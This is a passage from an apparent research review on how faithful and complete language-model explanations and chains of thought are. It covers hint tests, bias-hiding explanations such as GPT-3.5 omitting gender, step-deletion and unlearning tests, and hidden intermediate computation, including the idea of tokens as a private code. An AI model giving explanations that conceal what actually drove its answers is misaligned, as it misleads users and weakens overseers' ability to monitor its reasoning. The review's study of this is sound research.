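A text model's input can include the whole chain, so a missing step can't be blamed on a missed video frame. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues gave nine prompted text models software-generated formal proofs about cell biology, recipes and drone flights. The proofs averaged about 17 to 25 steps. A proof about a drone might start from its position and speed and conclude that it is about to crash. The models had to pick out the key steps, summarise the reasoning, and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a school pupil or the drone's pilot.

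The researchers measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, on a scale from 0 for the conclusion itself to 1 for the most distant step. Two graduate students chose steps from almost every part of the proofs, with an average distance of about 0.4. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion. A model that explained the factory accident the same way would mention the leak but leave out the valve.

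One of the biology messages left out the name of a disease. The proof concerned an immortal cell type that models glioblastoma, a brain cancer. A model given the full proof called the cells "cancer models". A message written from only the starting facts named glioblastoma, and all five people whose ratings Jobanputra and colleagues report for this pair preferred it. The later steps of the proof had already replaced the specific disease with a general term, so the preference for late steps may have contributed to the omission.

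Giving models the intermediate steps helped in some areas but not in others. For drones, raters preferred the message based on the full proof in 82.5% of comparisons. For biology, they preferred the full-proof message in 17.5% of comparisons and the message based on the starting facts in 45%, with no majority in the rest. The messages were supposed to be no longer than about 20 words, so a model given more steps had more to leave out.

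A model that prefers late steps may still include the early ones in an explanation. Five people rated summaries by four of the models and by a person. The human summaries averaged 4.80 for coverage, but Mistral 3.2 24B reached 4.63 and GPT-4.1-mini 4.60. These two wrote less concisely than the person, which evidently let them include most of the proof. The other two, both Llama models, scored 3.84 and 3.65.

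Llama 3.1 8B, the Llama model with the lowest coverage rating, was one of the three models whose texts most resembled the human ones on measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore. GPT-4.1-mini was not among those three, although people rated its coverage almost a point higher than Llama 3.1 8B's. The mismatch seen in the film study also appears in these texts.

Applying this to stories calls for caution for two reasons. First, the steps of a story are events in time rather than the logical inferences that make up a proof. Second, the comparison of key steps depends on the choices of two students, who may have had their own reasons for preferring earlier steps.

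In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) removed one to three consecutive sentences from news reports, Wikipedia articles and short stories, and asked 20 prompted text models to fill the gap. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how well each filler fitted the story. The correlation between these ratings and the resemblance scores never exceeded 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and for BERTScore it was at most 0.05.

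A filler gets a higher rating if it is consistent with the rest of the story. That standard is reasonable for fiction but too weak for explanations of real events. The burst tyre in the film example would connect a drive to a stop, but it did not happen. Hossain and colleagues did not score causal links separately, so their study is better evidence of the weakness of resemblance scores than of how often models omit a cause.

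### How many steps a model writes when it can choose

Ghermi and colleagues told the models how many events to write. Without that instruction, models divide the same causal relation into different numbers of steps. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) took 276 cause-effect pairs, such as "CO2 emissions" and "ocean acidification", from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X. They prompted nine text models to write every possible chain from the cause to the effect.

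For the 181 pairs from X, chains by OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 3.8 links and chains by Mistral Nemo averaged 5.4. Chains by Phi 4-mini averaged 11, but they included at least one runaway chain with 523 links. The number of chains per pair varied even more, from about four for Mistral Nemo to more than 20 for Llama 3.1 Nemotron. Models designed to reason at length did not consistently write longer chains than the others.

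A shorter chain is not necessarily less complete, since anyone can split a chain into smaller steps, as with the factory alarm. The study had no reference chains, so it cannot show which models left out something important.

Ten communication students judged 36 chains written by OpenAI's o1, with four students judging each chain. By majority vote, 27 chains had no broken links and 24 were coherent. But agreement between the students was close to chance, at 0.08 for broken links and 0.04 for coherence, where 1 is perfect agreement. Asked how they would write such a chain themselves, some students said theirs would be shorter and simpler, while others expected to include more detail.

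A test with a single reference chain can lower a model's score just because the model uses larger steps. Ghermi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the model the number of events, although the reference still determines which details the questions cover.

### Answers that bypass the path

A model may also skip the middle of a story because it can answer the question without that part. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studied this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, all prompted text models now at least two generations out of date. The models read stories built from causal chains and answered yes-or-no questions about whether one event caused another. Because they did not write explanations, the experiments can suggest why steps might go missing but do not measure how often they do.

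One shortcut was to assume that whatever comes first in the text is the cause. In one story, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which led to a charity fundraiser, but the text began with the fundraiser and worked backwards. Every sentence made clear which event caused which. GPT-4o still did much worse on stories told backwards than on stories told in causal order, and the gap tended to grow with the length of the chain. An accident report that opens with the accident also puts the effect before its causes.

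The other shortcut was to rely on general knowledge. Yamin and colleagues wrote a story in which a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which unexpectedly makes a woman happier. Asked whether the job led to her happiness, a model that relies on what usually happens will say no, although the story says otherwise. The researchers also assembled stories from real sentences about causes and effects, and compared causal relations that the model found normal with ones it found atypical:

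| Relation in the story | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer taken from the model's causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model's general knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model wrote out the causal graph of the whole story, and the researchers took the answer from the graph without asking the model again. Accuracy on the atypical relations rose from little better than chance to 93%, so the model could usually trace a causal path that it didn't use when answering directly. In a related experiment with the stories told backwards, the improvement disappeared when the researchers gave the model its graph along with the story and asked the question again. Yamin and colleagues suspect that seeing the story again let the model return to the shortcut.

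The same could happen with the factory. A model asked whether the budget cut led to the evacuation can say yes because budget cuts often lead to accidents. It could then explain its answer without mentioning the valve. Asking for the full graph first would make the valve harder to skip. But the models in the experiment were given the events and had to connect them, which is easier than noticing in a long incident file that a valve matters.

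### What fine-tuning on complete chains changed

Most of the results so far concern models that nobody had trained to write causal chains. One could suspect that the models simply did not know what a complete chain should look like. Ghermi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on chains from a training set of 14,175, taken from films that were not in the test set. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reference chains token by token. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several chains and training favours the ones with higher scores. The results on the film clips were:

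| Training | Similarity | Causal-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 21.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.3 | 24.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding similarity | 60.1 | 26.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding Causal-QA | 57.0 | 37.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then both rewards | 63.3 | 29.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised similarity by almost eight points and Causal-QA by three. The fine-tuned model's chains were closer to the references than those of any untrained model in the comparison, but the reader could answer only a quarter of the questions from them. On the silent films, similarity again rose more (from 52.7 to 56.6) than Causal-QA (from 16.5 to 19.3).

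The two scores have different scales, so eight points on one and three on the other are not directly comparable. The fourth row offers a better comparison. When the reward was the Causal-QA score, the same model gained 16 points on it, five times its gain from supervised fine-tuning, while its similarity score rose by only 2.4. The video therefore probably contained usable information that the supervised model left out of its chains.

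Part of that gain could come from learning to write what the reader model scores highly, since the same small model provided both the rewards and the final score. To check, Ghermi and colleagues had a different model, not used in training, grade some of the chains from 0 to 5. Its average grade rose from 2.59 without training to 2.83 after supervised fine-tuning, and to 2.92 after the combined training in the last row. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement and improved more than the wording. The researchers do not report a grade for the model in the fourth row.

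This is the closest evidence here for the claim that fine-tuned language models learn to match a good explanation's meaning while losing its causal links. It is indirect, because the fine-tuned model worked from video and the text models in the other studies were prompted. A text model fine-tuned on written explanations would have the same training objective but an easier task in one respect, since the sticking valve would be recorded in the incident file, whereas a video model could miss it between two frames. It is therefore uncertain how much of the gap between similarity and causal content would remain. The results with prompted text models suggest that some of it would, because Llama 3.1 8B had whole proofs in its input and still combined high resemblance with low coverage.

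## Testing whether the written steps are the ones the model used

A full account of the factory accident would explain to the manager why the staff evacuated, but the model may have reached its verdict some other way. Researchers test which steps a model used by changing the prompt or the written steps and checking whether the answer changes. Adding a cue to the prompt, or altering a fact in it, can reveal a factor that the explanation omits. Editing the written steps can only show whether those steps mattered, because researchers can't edit a step that the model never wrote.

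### Planting a hint

The hint test starts with a multiple-choice question that a model has already answered. The researcher adds a cue favouring another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and asks the question again. If the model switches to B, the researcher attributes the switch to the cue and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The test ignores cases in which the model keeps its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains that this design is appealing because the researcher knows about the planted cue, whereas the model's actual reasoning may be too complex to establish.

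In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used such cues and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the cues changed their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, but later papers quote their result differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says that these models reported relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, quotes 39% for one of them, DeepSeek-R1.

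Young then showed how much these rates depend on the method used to classify the explanations. He collected 10,276 cases in which 12 openly available reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified each explanation in three ways. A search for 38 phrase patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of cases. When a panel of three language models voted on the cases without a match, the total rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the explanation gave the hint as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of cases.

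The gap was much larger for some hints than for others:

| Type of hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's opinion, such as a professor's | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

In a typical disputed case, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis of the chemical properties also leads to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model attributes its answer to the analysis.

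Young considers both readings defensible, but they suit different purposes. The stricter count is better for judging how well the explanation covers the model's reasoning. The model had changed its answer to match the hint, so an explanation that credits independent analysis gives the wrong cause. The mention is still somewhat useful because a reader who sees the professor's name can remove his opinion from the prompt and ask again.

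The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% by the same two classifiers, compared with 39% in the 2025 study, which used different prompts and another version of the model. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate. A single admission rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also describes how it identified admissions.

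### Contradictions without a planted hint

A hint test covers one cue chosen in advance, and few real prompts contain a cue like a Stanford professor's opinion. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unexplained influences without planting any. They generated 4,834 pairs of comparison questions that differ only in the order of the two things compared. In one pair, the first question is whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second is whether the salt flat is south of the river.

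The correct answer to one of the two questions must be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first in 198 of 200 attempts and no to the second in 126 of 200. In the published example for the first question, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. In one explanation for the second, it instead argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but neither mentions that the order of the places affected the answer.

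Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to favour yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors had to be in the same direction. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs).

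These figures are much lower than those from hint tests, but the two are not comparable. A hint test counts only cases where the cue changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including the many that the models answered consistently. Their method also detects a hidden influence only when it makes a model's answers to the two versions of a question inconsistent.

The contradictions may instead arise because rewording a question changes the facts a model recalls. The written steps might then be the ones the model used, but based on different facts each time. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that the biases are systematic, particularly where a model keeps the same facts for one version of a question but alters them for the other. They also found that they could partly predict a model's bias towards yes or no from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning.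 They call their evidence preliminary, and differences in the recalled facts could still explain some of the contradictory pairs.

### Editing the written steps

A more direct way to test a chain of thought is to alter it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Answers did not always depend more on the steps when the steps improved accuracy more. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing out the steps raised accuracy by just one percentage point, but the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other set except the algebra problems.

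The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the whole population own at least four. The researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model had followed the altered reasoning rather than the question.

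In a third experiment, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with dots. The dots gave the model as much computing time as the original words, but its accuracy did not improve. So the benefit of the written steps did not come from extra computing time alone, at least in this 2023 model.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes deleting a step, which tests whether the model needs it, from inserting an error, which tests whether a wrong step constrains what follows. Either result of inserting an error can mislead. If the error has no effect, the model may have read the step, noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, which *RFEval* (2026) calls a silent correction. If the error does have an effect, the model may still have used very little of the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that sensitivity to corrupted reasoning depended on where the text stated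 the answer. A model that merely copies a stated answer will seem to depend on its steps whenever the corruption changes that answer.

### Why one deletion proves little

Researchers have since applied these tests to individual sentences. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it returned to its original answer, which they call sufficiency. These are some of the results for school mathematics problems:

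| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning with low necessity as "decorative" if it also fails to improve accuracy. But low necessity alone may just mean that the text repeats itself. In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about a film review that reads "very, very slow", including that "slow" points to a flaw, that the tone is critical and that the writer is dissatisfied. Each sentence alone was enough to produce the verdict "negative", so deleting one was unlikely to change the verdict while the other four remained.

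The same can happen in an explanation of the factory accident. Suppose the model writes "The valve stuck" in its second sentence and "Because the valve was stuck, pressure built up" in its third. If a researcher deletes only the second sentence, the model can get the same fact from the third. If he deletes only the third, the model can work out the pressure from the second. Both sentences would have a necessity of zero even if the model's answer depended entirely on the valve being stuck. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) makes the general point that when a decision has several causes, each enough by itself, every one of them has a necessity of zero.

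Deleting more of the chain can show whether a sentence was redundant or unused. If the answer stays the same when either sentence about the valve is deleted but changes when both are, the two were redundant. If the answer stays the same when the entire chain is deleted, the model did not need the text, though it may still have used it when it was there. Inserting an error can show whether it did. If a false statement about the valve changes the answer, the model was using the text.

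Basu and Chakraborty compared answers with and without any reasoning. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with reasoning and 2% without, although deleting a single sentence almost never mattered. The 2% is a suspicious baseline for concluding that the sentences were redundant, because without reasoning the same model also scored 3% on deciding whether a review was positive or negative, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers tried three prompt formats to rule out a formatting problem, and the score stayed near zero. A score so far below chance still suggests that the model often returned no usable answer.

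The result for o4-mini raises a similar doubt. On the reviews, a single sentence restored the model's original verdict only 1.6% of the time, even though only two verdicts were possible. Its high necessity may therefore include failed responses that the test counted as changed answers.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models use their written steps, and o4-mini is their strongest example. However, *RFEval* reports that such training can make reasoning less faithful. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also found that rewarding only correct answers could raise accuracy without making the written steps more important to the answer.

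One way to catch smaller effects is to measure the model's confidence instead of waiting for its answer to flip. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time and calculated

$$\text{loss of confidence} = \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

where $L$ is the margin by which the model favours the correct answer over the best alternative. If the margin falls from 4 to 3, the loss is 25, although the answer stays the same.

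Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, had losses above 96 on school mathematics, so they depended heavily on their steps. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of a set of logic problems right, but its loss was −52.5. The negative value means that the written steps affected its confidence, but corrupting them made it favour the correct answer more strongly.

Ye and colleagues also found that corrupting a step did the most damage 70 to 85% of the way through a chain, and that later steps added little or even did harm. However, they removed everything after the corrupted step, so the model had almost no reasoning to work from when the error came early, and a nearly complete chain ending in an error when it came late. This design may partly explain where the damage peaked, especially if models give extra weight to the last result they read.

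### Changing the facts in the question

Altering the question can reveal a factor that is missing from the text, which none of the deletion tests can do. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender.

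Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general procedure. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The model under test answers each version many times. For a concept with $K$ alternative values, the causal effect is

$$CE = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x_k)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

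where $x$ is the original question, $x_k$ is the version with the $k$-th alternative value, and $P(Y)$ is the model's distribution of answers. The term $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. If changing the ages leaves the answers as they were, the causal effect of age is zero.

The researchers also measure how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' causal effects. In the nursing example, gender had a large effect but the explanations never mentioned it, which lowers the score. The procedure also identifies the missing factor, so a developer knows what to correct and a user knows when to be careful. In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found explanations that hid the influence of social bias and of safety measures. On medical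 questions, it found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

A high score does not guarantee that explanations are complete. Halving how often every factor is mentioned leaves the correlation unchanged, so explanations that mention each factor half as often as they should can score as well as ones that mention it every time it matters. The procedure also misses any concept that the second model does not list.

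Changing one factor at a time can also mislead when each factor is sufficient on its own. Suppose a bank's model would refuse a loan for either a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. Changing only the income or only the default leaves the refusal in place, so neither factor appears to have an effect, and an explanation that correctly cites both looks unfaithful. The size of an effect also depends on the change made. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), which tested the factors that models cited for their decisions, found higher necessity scores with stronger interventions. Its results cover the top three factors that a model named, and do not show whether the list was complete.

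### Removing knowledge from the model

Deleting a sentence such as "Metal conducts heat" from a chain of thought doesn't remove the fact from the model, which can still supply it itself. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to remove such facts from the model.

They split each chain into sentences. For one sentence at a time, they adjusted some of the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce that sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. They then asked the original question again and had the model answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. If the answer changed, they inferred that the model had used the knowledge in that sentence. To check that the adjustment had not damaged the model more generally, they tested it on 20 other questions from the same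 set. On average, at least 94% of those answers stayed the same. The model's score on a general knowledge exam also barely changed.

Tutek and colleagues applied this method to four small models and four sets of questions. The share of chains with at least one sentence whose removal changed the answer ranged from 22% to 71%. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, that share was higher than the share of chains in which an inserted mistake changed the answer. Tests that edit only the text may therefore underestimate how often the written steps match what the model relies on.

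An unchanged answer is again ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues note that the procedure may have failed to erase the knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the explanation may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also found that the answer changed more often where the erasure was more thorough (a correlation of 0.94), which they take as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But more thorough erasure could also do more unintended damage to the model's ability to answer the question at hand, and the checks on other questions might not detect this.

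The method applies only when a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so it excludes the cases in which the reasoning changed the answer. It shows that the model relies on the knowledge a sentence expresses, but does not show that the model read the sentence. A whole chain also counts as faithful if the model used just one of its sentences, regardless of what the chain leaves out.

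People could not easily pick out the sentences that mattered. Their ratings of how strongly individual sentences supported the model's answer had a correlation of 0.15 with the effect of erasing those sentences. This fits the earlier finding that readers cannot judge how a model uses its own text by reading it.

### Testing whether an explanation is sufficient

The tests so far examine particular cues, facts or sentences. A sufficiency test can detect that something is missing without anyone having to guess what it is. The classic version applies to explanations that highlight some of the words in the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula as

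$$SUFF = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original answer given the full input, and $s(x^R)$ is its score for the same answer when it sees just the highlighted words. If the score hardly drops, those words were enough.

Most chatbot explanations are free text, so researchers can't test them by keeping only the highlighted words of the input. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, consider all the other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. Given that explanation, it then writes alternative inputs that would fit it. The model answers those inputs too, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. If the answers vary, the explanation has left out something that affects the answer.

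Suppose the model reads the factory's incident file, judges the tank unsafe to restart, and explains that the plant was badly maintained. If asked to write other incident files that fit this explanation, it might describe a stuck valve in one and peeling paint in another. If it then judges the tank unsafe in the first file and safe in the second, "badly maintained" does not fully explain its original verdict.

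The result depends on which alternative inputs are considered. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever a model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "badly maintained" may be a sufficient explanation in a region where every badly maintained plant has stuck valves. Nguyen and colleagues use the model to generate the alternatives, which tests the explanation against the model's own estimate of which inputs are likely.

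Nguyen and colleagues call this a favourable setting, but the explanations were generally insufficient. Larger and more accurate models did little better. The scores agreed with tests that target a particular factor, where both were possible. The model's internal activity also predicted the best and worst scores.

If the model can write sensible alternatives, a low score is good evidence that an explanation is incomplete, though it does not identify the missing factor. A high score is weaker evidence that the explanation is complete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that sufficient reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer, but the model may not have relied on it, as with the schoolbook account of 36 + 59. An explanation that only repeated the verdict might also score well, because the model would tend to invent inputs to match the verdict.

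Some studies use "sufficient" for a different property. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) tested whether explanations of science questions still led language models to the correct answer after researchers limited their length. Shorter explanations often did, until the limit became too severe. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations account for a model's own answer, so the two results do not conflict.

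### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests make chain of thought seem less faithful than it is. A model's internal computation is spread over many parts that work in parallel, and any written account has to compress it. An explanation that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning.

One study began by repeating the hint test on three small models with three kinds of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata that contained the answer, and black squares that marked an option. For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. With metadata and black squares, nearly all of the explanations left it out.

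Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on the failed explanations. In the first, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. The second was the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues. For one Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could apply the test to contained a sentence that passed.

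These results show that the text often affected the answer, but not that the text was complete. A chain passes the unlearning test even if the model used only one of its sentences, and the dots test shows only that something in the text made a difference. An explanation can pass both tests and still omit the hint that changed the answer.

Their next argument concerns repeated sampling. If an omission comes from compression, a model that explains itself many times should sometimes include the hint. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses to each question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and calculated

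$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. Here $n$ is the number of responses kept and $c$ is the number of those that mention the hint. The fraction is the chance that $k$ responses, drawn at random, all leave the hint out. Faithful@$k$ is therefore the chance that at least one of the $k$ mentions it.

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it's score rose to nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-square hints, the scores of all three hardly rose. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with every kind of hint, but most with the professor hint.

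Zaman and Srivastava take the steady rise as evidence of incomplete reporting rather than occasional, random faithfulness. However, the formula means the score can never fall as $k$ grows. If every explanation had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, faithful@16 would be about 0.89. If the chance were 0.2%, faithful@16 would be about 0.03, and the curve would look flat. The difference between the hints could therefore mean only that models mention professors occasionally and metadata almost never.

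Repeated sampling shows that a model can report the professor's influence, so a single explanation that omits it does not prove that the model is unable to report it. This helps a researcher who can collect 16 explanations and search them for mentions of the hint, but a user who reads only one is still as likely to get an explanation that omits it. Repeated sampling does not help in this way when the small models are given metadata hints.

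The strongest part of the reply traces the route by which a hint takes effect. Zaman and Srivastava compared two changes in the probability that a model gives the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the question without the hint, $x_h$ is the question with it, and $c$ and $c_h$ are the chains of thought the model wrote for each. The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping $c$, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping $c_h$. They use only chains that do not mention the hint.

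With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. The direct effect tended to be larger for metadata, while the indirect effect tended to be larger for black squares. A hint can therefore influence the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. If the incident file includes a note in which an inspector blames the budget cut, for example, the model might select facts that make the budget look decisive and then base its verdict on them. Its explanation would list facts that did lead to the verdict but leave out why the model chose them.

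That is a good reply to anyone who regards such reasoning as purely post-hoc, but it doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because the explanation still omits the inspector's note. The indirect effect may also be partly trivial. If the chain of thought already states the hinted answer, the model may copy that answer without using the argument before it, which is the problem that *The Last Word Often Wins* identified.

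The initial count is also in some doubt. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether an explanation mentioned the hint. Its labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

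The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is useful when applied to what the text asserts. "The equilibrium constant favours B" omits the professor's opinion but may correctly report a calculation that contributed to the answer. "I worked this out independently and arrived at B" is false if the professor's opinion changed the answer. Both explanations are incomplete because they leave out a cause, but only the second makes a false claim about the model's reasoning.

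An explanation can be inadequate without saying anything false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) varied ordinary prompts and found chains of thought that named no incorrect cause but gave no basis for predicting what the model would do. If an explanation should help a reader predict, check or correct the outcome, these omissions are faults, even if one doesn't call them unfaithful.

When a model explains itself after answering, behavioural tests also cannot show why the explanation omits a factor known to have changed the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes two possibilities. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used the factor, or it may have used the factor without mentioning it. The text looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

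## How a model can reach an answer through steps it does not write

A language model computes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the text so far as embeddings, each later layer transforms the output of the one below, and the last produces the probabilities for the next token. Researchers call one run through the stack a forward pass, and the numbers inside it activations. Because each layer works on the results of earlier ones, a model can work out an intermediate result partway up the stack and use it a few layers later, before it has written a word.

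### Two steps in one pass

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Working this out requires two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word "Texas".

The researchers found a group of features (patterns of activity that represent particular concepts) for Texas inside the model. The Dallas features fed into the Texas features, which promoted the word "Austin". To test whether the Texas features were only a by-product, the researchers replaced them with the ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the intermediate step. It also had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one.

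In the addition, too, the model followed two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits and a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model's own explanation included carrying the one, but the tracing showed no such step.

These cases need different fixes. The bare answer "Austin" leaves out a step the model took, so adding "Dallas is in Texas" makes the explanation more complete. Adding steps to the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would not help, because the model did not use that method. The explanation would have to describe the estimate and the last digits instead.

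Each finding comes from a single prompt. The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't show how common either pattern is.

### What written tokens add

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. The order of the layers also matters. Suppose a model recognises that Dallas is in Texas only in its upper layers but looks up state capitals in its lower ones. It can't combine the two facts in one pass, because results pass only from lower layers to higher ones. If it writes "Texas", the word enters the lowest layer on the next pass, and every layer can use it.

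*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, argues from this limit that a long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. Levy and colleagues cite theoretical results that support this view, showing that a model that accumulates tokens can compute more than it can in a single pass, at least in specially constructed cases.

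Written tokens also store results, such as the 13 in the triangle problem. But the extra passes that come with them might help even if the words mean nothing. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a chain of thought with dots and found no benefit. A year later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks and found that meaningless dots did help. In one task, the model had to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. This splits into many small independent checks, so the model can do some of them at each dot and combine the results at the end. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but not a longer chain of steps. The models also needed special training before they could use the dots.

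In *State over Tokens*, Levy and colleagues question whether useful tokens have to mean what they appear to mean. They regard reasoning tokens as computational state, the data a process saves so that it can continue, rather than as a log of what it did. They extend their Catalan example with a program that adds 10 to every number before writing it down. The program writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtracts 10 when it reads each number back. It reports the correct answer, 42, but anyone who takes the written numbers at face value will misread all of them.

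The example shows that a private code is possible, but it does not show that models use one. The simpler half of the argument is enough to explain missing steps. A state does not have to contain a step that the model can repeat at any time without writing it, or one that it will never use again.

### Influences that never need a mention

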